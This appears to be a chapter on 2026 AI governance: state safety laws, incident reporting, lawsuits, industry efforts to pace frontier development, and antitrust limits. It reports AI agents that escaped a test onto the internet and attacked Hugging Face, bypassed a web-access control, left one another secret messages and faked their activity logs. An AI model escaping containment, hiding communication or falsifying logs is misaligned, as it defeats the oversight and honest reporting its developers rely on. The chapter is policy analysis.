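New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

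The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September 2026, when Mission Local reviewed the state laws. Congress could pass one that overrides state laws (*pre-emption*), or it could ban state regulation of AI and put nothing in its place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban of that kind from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

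People who want a single federal law argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that Washington is better placed to handle threats to national security. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed SB 1047, still prefers federal regulation. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At that rate, a five-day violation could cost more than California's maximum fine.

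These are good reasons to replace state laws with a federal law that is at least as strict, but not to remove them before that law exists. SB 53 already allows for an orderly replacement. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead if that rule is no weaker.

### How incident reporting became a legal duty

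AI companies agreed to share information about risks before any law required it, first in their White House commitments and then through the Frontier Model Forum. SB 53 made part of this sharing mandatory by requiring developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

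Legislators made the duty narrower before they passed it. The Assembly's analysis records that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The final text has four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
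- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI might not have had to report this. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, which left only the fourth kind of incident in the definition. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But it was unclear in July whether the agents had tried to deceive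 OpenAI, and it was even harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Jonathan Snow, a state official, confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that there was deception, but the condition about catastrophic risk must still be met. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since officials would otherwise receive too many reports of minor incidents such as stolen passwords. But unreleased models attacking another company is the kind of event legislators wanted to hear about when they included "loss of control"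 in the bill.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report only if a model was deceptive and the danger has grown, though officials often need a report to find out whether either is true. They would require reports of any event likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, with longer deadlines for less urgent cases. Even when an incident must be reported, the report now has to include little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident as California, so the gap exists in all three states.

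The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. METR's investigators had access because OpenAI allowed it, and OpenAI set the terms. They could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

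OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may be sincere, but it also serves the company's interest, because OpenAI had already taken on the burden of disclosure and a broader duty would put the same burden on its rivals.

### Suing after the event

Liability also binds companies, whether or not legislators foresaw the kind of incident involved. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much more general laws instead of SB 53's penalties. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other prohibits public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community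 shares.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that the models had escaped. He also alleges that it broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. According to the complaint, other people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Such a cost is an externality. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which may be a reason to sue them too but does not show that OpenAI took enough care.

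The investigation has already revealed facts that SB 53 did not. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company still refuses to give details of all of them.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and far more if it counted every customer OpenAI misled. The court orders probably matter more than the fines, because they could force changes before a worse accident.

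Having to pay damages after an accident is a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets and an accident would cause $2 trillion in damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident from 2% to 1% saves the public an expected $20 billion. It saves the company only $2 billion, because the company cannot pay more than it has. If the precaution costs $5 billion, it is worth far more to the public than it costs, but a company that worries only about lawsuits will not buy it. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy, but victims would still bear any harm beyond that.

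Lawsuits are also limited because victims need to trace the harm to a particular model, and a case can take years while new models appear every few months. California's legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after the industry lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

Some campaigners want the courts to act before any catastrophe. Four days before Bonta filed his case, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law on unfair business practices. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that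 the groups want to halt further development. A judge can sensibly order one company to repair its testing environment, but freezing the work of five companies under a general consumer law is a much larger step, and a legislature has more authority to take it.

### What the laws leave open

None of these laws gives developers a common technical standard. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, according to the Assembly's analysis. Developers must instead explain how they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but such practices exist only if the industry has reached a consensus. Two companies can both comply even if they test the same ability in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about how dangerous their models are.

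The laws also do little to help rivals learn from one another. Incident reports in California go to the state, which keeps them out of public records. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without company names or trade secrets. If one developer's agents find a way out of a common type of test environment, its competitors need to know within hours or days. For now, whether they find out depends on the companies' voluntary agreement in the Frontier Model Forum. Arnold and Llerena add that some states limit whom officials can tell about the risks of models that developers use internally, even though that information may matter most to national security.

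Under all of these laws, a company that publishes its framework, runs its tests and files its reports can still develop more capable models as fast as it likes.

The EU can fine foreign developers that want to do business in Europe, or block their models, but this does little about models whose weights are already public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has said of such models that "the genie is out of the bottle."

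### Whether law alone could close the gaps

Legislators could close most of these gaps. On 7 December 2026, members of California's legislature introduced several bills, two of which Mowshowitz (2026) analyses in *RTFB*. AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. SB 27, by Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow, which the government would adjust over time. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a proposal to station independent auditors inside the leading companies.

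Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law of this kind would bind even the company that least wants to cooperate. Legislators could also require developers to warn one another of dangerous flaws, and could admit foreign models to the market only if their makers accept inspection, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. On this view, the present gaps in the law result mostly from the companies' own lobbying. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI was among the bill's opponents. If so, waiting for companies to agree would mean depending on those that weakened the rules.

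The case against strict laws starts with the limits of what officials know. California's law carefully defined a dangerous incident, but the definition failed to cover the first serious one, less than a year after the governor signed the law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that lawmakers should therefore start with transparency. A limit on research computing works only if inspectors can tell research from other uses of the same chips, and the companies' engineers are best able to show them how. A strict law in one state might also lead developers to move the work elsewhere. And if only American companies had to slow down, foreign ones would catch up.

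The first of these objections is weaker than it looks. Officials know too little partly because they lack the legal power to find out more, and auditors with a legal right of entry could learn much of what companies now keep to themselves. Legislators can require audits, increase penalties and widen the duty to report incidents without the companies' agreement, so they have little reason to wait for it.

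Law is less adequate for tasks that depend on what only the developers know. Legislators can order companies to use a common test for dangerous abilities, but somebody first has to invent one that works, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons was inconclusive. A limit on how fast AI advances would require an even better measure, because the government would have to know how capable unreleased models are to decide when to tighten or relax the limit. Neither California nor American companies can solve the separate problem of foreign developers without the cooperation of those developers or their governments.

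## The attempt of 2026 to agree on a slower pace of AI development

During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing faster than their work on safety, but each of their companies would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Between June and December, they and their employees tried to solve this collective action problem through open letters, private talks, a pact at the White House and delays to their own models. Their goal was *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

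### Finding out who else would slow down

At Davos early in the year, Hassabis and Amodei favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Such a conditional offer is easy to make, because nobody has to act on it until all the others have accepted. In June, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of new code in its codebase, and that the world lacked the tools to pace this acceleration if it kept compounding, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Competitors could infer from this both that Anthropic worried about the speed of development and that it was moving fast itself.

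In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own work. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Unlike earlier theoretical arguments, the incident gave every developer the same evidence of danger at the same time.

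On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing it. The 1,171 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

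The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of slowing later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted to slow down before July without being sure that their counterparts did.

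Common knowledge can sometimes change what a company does. In the earlier example where customers and regulators cut the profit from racing alone from 9 to 5, a company did better by taking care if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A public statement that raises its estimate from 60% to 70% therefore changes its best choice from racing to taking care, even though nobody has promised anything. If racing alone still earns 9, no statement can make taking care the better choice.

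### Amodei's three steps

Insiders became more outspoken in early September. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened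 to it.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment.

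He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess the alignment of models during training as well as afterwards. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
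2. *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

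Anthropic took the unusual course of committing itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In the game described earlier, a company has a selfish reason to accept inspection if the inspectors also visit its rival. Anthropic let inspectors in first, so its rivals could learn whether it was keeping its word before it could learn the same about them. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by doing this, but it would lose much more by slowing down alone.

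### Agreement within hours

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter article *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would also use them. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them.

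A general endorsement of pacing is what game theorists call *cheap talk*, a message sent without giving anything up. A company that intends to race has as much reason to endorse pacing as one that intends to slow down, because it gains if other companies believe it. Altman's promise on evaluators is worth more because outsiders can check whether the evaluators arrive.

A few days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that he compared this to aviation, where competing companies have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison fits the sharing of safety methods, which benefits every company, but it fits an agreement to slow development less well, because airlines can share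 lessons from near misses without agreeing to fly fewer planes.

The US government was less receptive. Trump dismissed warnings about existential threats as fabrications. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. The employees' request in July and the second and third steps of Amodei's plan all relied on the US government, so the companies had to either persuade it or start without it.

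### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought the companies' leaders together and obtained what he called a "morally binding" agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its signatories: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

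The one-page accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test its alignment and stop it from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team manages these controls.
3. An external auditor verifies that they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the team, reviews the auditor's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

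The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord has no legal force, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

Parts of the accord go beyond the chemical industry's original code, which let every company assess itself. Under the accord, an external auditor could find faults that a company's own staff had missed or hidden. But each company appoints its own auditor, and the companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices. Deutscher points out that such controls can fail, since the model that attacked Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

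None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop more capable models. This probably explains why Huang, who had rejected Amodei's call to slow down, could sign the accord with him seventeen days later. In the two-company game, the accord may help reveal carelessness, but it does not change the reward for racing.

The signers and their host also disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and treated the matter as largely settled. If voters and legislators share his view, the accord could delay legislation, as unenforced codes can when the public overestimates them.

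### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, turned to legislation. His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. It also discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models and can block both releases and internal training.
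3. *Embedded evaluators.* The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Once models reach certain levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

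The first three principles would mostly extend rules that already exist somewhere. California requires developers to summarize their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and the EU can take a model off its market. The last two would be new because they would restrict the speed of development.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but adds that liability alone is not enough, because companies' incentives differ from the public's. Such a law has better prospects than it had in September, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that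 the White House may respond coolly.

Much of the programme was still only a proposal in early December:

| Proposal | What anyone had committed to |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun, and Altman has said OpenAI will follow |
| Coordination among democracies | Three American companies are working together on safety, without an announced limit on speed |
| Global coordination | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
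| Official power to block training | None, since only a law can create it |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Capability limits | OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits |

### What a 14-day wait achieves

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, the model can still help with safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

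An example with made-up numbers shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose that researchers need 120 days to build the next model with the help of the current one, and that a newly trained model would cut this to 60 days. While they wait to use the new model, they continue with the older one at half the speed, so every two days of waiting delay the next model by one day. A 14-day wait postpones it from day 60 to day 67, a 60-day wait to day 90, and a 90-day wait to day 105.

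Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days. The interval that Amodei proposes for the law would add at most 360 to 540 days.

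Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Häggström has the stronger case if the aim is to gain time for alignment research, because 14 days is so short. The wait is more useful as a trial of the rule, because Anthropic has to work out which research counts as improving capabilities and how to keep a model out of it. Legislators will need answers to both questions if they want to impose a longer wait on all AI companies.

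### What a slowdown has to measure

Companies cannot show that they have slowed down, or check that their rivals have, unless they agree on what to measure. The three main candidates are the computing power that goes into a model, what the model can do, and how much AI contributes to research on the next one. A developer can usually evade a limit on one of these by making progress through the others.

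Computing power is physical, so inspectors can count chips and monitor large data centres. Several proposals for international agreements depend on this. But a limit on computing power does not restrict gains in efficiency. If developers needed half as much computing power each year for the same result, a fixed limit would let their models improve as if the limit were doubling every year.

On 4 December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Someone replied that the strongest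 Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶. Even so, the disclosure makes a limit on computing look less reliable than it did when legislators chose that threshold.

OpenAI prefers to measure capability, specifically by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each fragment of text that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next, the model's *loss* is the average of −ln p over a long text, and its *perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Both fall as the model gets better at prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

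He published OpenAI's own loss figures, which the company measures on internal code it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. The typical probability p (the geometric mean) therefore rose from about 37% to 47%. The models became far more capable even though their predictions improved only modestly.

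Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on shared limits, defined by loss together with other measurements. Each developer would promise to stay below a limit until it had passed a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss suits this purpose because it reflects gains in efficiency that a limit on computing would not account for. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

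Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described several drawbacks. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. A common test is possible in principle, but its text would have to stay out of every company's training data, and it would have to allow for the different ways models divide text into fragments.

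A deeper problem is that loss measures a model only after pretraining. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, developers train the model further by rewarding outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Developers under a limit on loss could therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". If he is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI more capable and harder to control.

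In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed developers to work harder on the later stages of training. Halving the speed would still be a large effect for a limit on one metric, but it would be far from stopping progress.

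The use of AI in research is the measure closest to the danger that prompted Amodei's essay, but it is also the hardest of the three to observe. A company's records can show which model ran on which project, but they cannot easily show whether the project was safety or capability research, since a better method of training a model to follow instructions may be both. A limit on this use also would not cover progress from human ideas and larger computing budgets. A sound agreement would have to combine all three measures to detect a developer who stayed within one limit by exceeding another.

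### Where OpenAI and Anthropic differ

The two companies are closer on the choice of measure than they first appear. Pachocki wants to combine loss with other measurements, and Kaplan regards loss as useful but incomplete. They differ more on who should do the checking. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor one that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November mentions an outside verifier, while Kaplan's article calls for evaluators inside the companies. Amodei also wants a law to back those evaluators.

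This difference matters because a developer under a cap gains by making its models look weaker than they are. A company that tests itself on private code could switch to harder code and report a higher loss without its competitors knowing. An evaluator with access to several companies could catch this by running the same test on all their models. Altman has promised to admit evaluators, so OpenAI may accept outside checks in practice even though its essays on pacing leave them out.

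The exchange of loss curves was a small success. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where it stands. Kaplan did the same within twelve days, writing that he was "responding in kind". This is the step-by-step openness that Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019. The formal models described earlier suggest that the loss curves will support restraint only if the companies expect to keep responding to each other for some time.

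### What embedded evaluators have done so far

Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, like employees. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Around the same time, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

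METR's finding shows why this kind of access is useful, because outsiders cannot otherwise see how much AI contributes to a company's research. That contribution is one of the three quantities that a pacing agreement would have to measure. The finding was also awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown and preparing to sell shares. It gave critics a figure for how fast the company was accelerating, and Anthropic could not dismiss the source as hostile or uninformed.

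The arrangement is new and depends on Anthropic's consent. METR's November findings came before the 14-day wait, so they cannot show whether Anthropic will keep to it. Anthropic is also at a disadvantage because outsiders can publish unwelcome facts about its work but not yet about its competitors' work. Evaluators at one company cannot tell that company whether the others have slowed down. If OpenAI and Google admitted them too, each company would learn of a breach sooner, and faster detection can decide whether cooperation holds in the repeated game.

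### Developers outside an agreement

Bessent objects that Chinese developers would not join a slowdown, and said that if they pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". This is the most common argument against a slowdown, and a weaker form of it applies to any developer that stays out, including small companies and the makers of open-weight models.

Amodei replies that American companies can take reasonable precautions because they are ahead, and that the United States can slow China by other means. He puts the lead over Chinese developers at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, American companies can gain only as much time for safety work as the length of their lead before the Chinese companies catch up, however much they slow down. With a six-month lead, for example, American companies that slow to half speed are caught after twelve months. They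 have made six months' worth of progress in that time, so they have gained six months for safety work. If they slow by only a fifth, the Chinese companies take thirty months to catch up, but the time gained is again six months.

A lead of six to twelve months therefore allows a delay of at most six to twelve months before Chinese developers catch up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. His own estimate of the lead covers at most one year of that, so the rest has to come from measures that slow Chinese developers or persuade them to slow down. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because some followers learn from the leaders' published work and from the answers of the leaders' models, and so would progress more slowly if the leaders did. It would be too optimistic if the lead is closer to 93 days, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the Anthropic model it trailed on one index.

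Export controls are the main measure for lengthening the lead. Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills on them (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and Mowshowitz supports all three based on what he knows about them. But the controls work by denying Chinese companies computing power, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs weakens the case for them too. If a company can build a frontier model with fewer operations than outsiders had assumed, it also needs fewer restricted chips. The controls probably still slow Chinese research, but they may not extend the lead by as many months as their supporters hope.

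The remaining possibility is an agreement with China. Amodei's first essay describes several possible agreements of increasing difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one is for both countries to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The comparison helps explain why both sides might agree, but it is less helpful on verification because missiles are much easier to count than training runs.

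The two governments have begun more modest contacts. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either side how fast the other is developing AI, so it cannot yet support a limit on speed.

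Some critics think Amodei's order of steps is wrong. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a risk as large as the one he describes requires rules that reach beyond one group of countries. It recommends developing verification through a process in the UN General Assembly, and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's own long-term plan puts international coordination first.

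A domestic start seems the better choice, provided that the slowdown stays within the American lead. American officials could find out which measurements work and which ones companies evade, and then offer China something tested. They would also be asking China to accept limits that the United States had already accepted. The UN route would cover more countries, but most of them have no frontier developer to restrain, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, could refuse to take part. Once the lead has gone, a domestic slowdown is a poor substitute for an agreement with China, so both governments have a reason to negotiate before then.

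### Conduct by December

Anthropic has changed its conduct the most. Besides pausing general releases, it has delayed pretraining its next model until January and will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dozens of the company's technical employees had recently switched from building capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior leaders of capability research. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

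These moves require a greater sacrifice than an endorsement on social media, so rivals can learn more from them. But Anthropic tied the length of its delay to its own progress rather than to what anyone else does. It would have given competitors a stronger reason to respond if it had offered to extend the delay by a further month for each one that matched it, with evaluators confirming that they had.

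Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had also slowed down, pausing the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They named no outsider who could confirm the pause. In the Fudenberg and Koh model in which each company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, that delay can be enough to keep both racing. Altman has also put off selling shares to the public until OpenAI can "make confident safety decisions", which spares the company some of the pressure that Anthropic has faced since November.

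The other signatories of the accord have shown fewer signs of slowing. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed the recent leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. On 7 December, in an interview with MIT Technology Review, Pachocki was still asking rival laboratories to agree on a stopping point.

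## Antitrust law and the danger of collusion

If OpenAI's rivals accepted Pachocki's invitation to agree on a stopping point, they might all be breaking the law. *Antitrust law* forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition, because companies that agree to sell the public less usually do so for their own benefit. A judge could see an agreement to slow AI development for safety as very similar.

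### What section 1 forbids

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Its first section outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, so American courts have developed two ways of applying it.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, without asking why the companies made them. These agreements, which include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, are illegal *per se*. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the Supreme Court treats them this way because they are very likely to harm competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The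 plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Courts applying either test do not consider whether an agreement is good for society as a whole. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition was dangerous in its own case.

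AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. Safety works as a defence only when the cooperation also improves the market, so they would do better to argue that it gives customers something they want, such as a reliable way to compare products.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their loss. If 20 million subscribers each lost $10 because improvements arrived late, the companies would owe $600 million, and a court could make any one of them pay all of it. Section 1 is also a criminal law, although prosecutors mostly use it against secret price-fixing and similar schemes.

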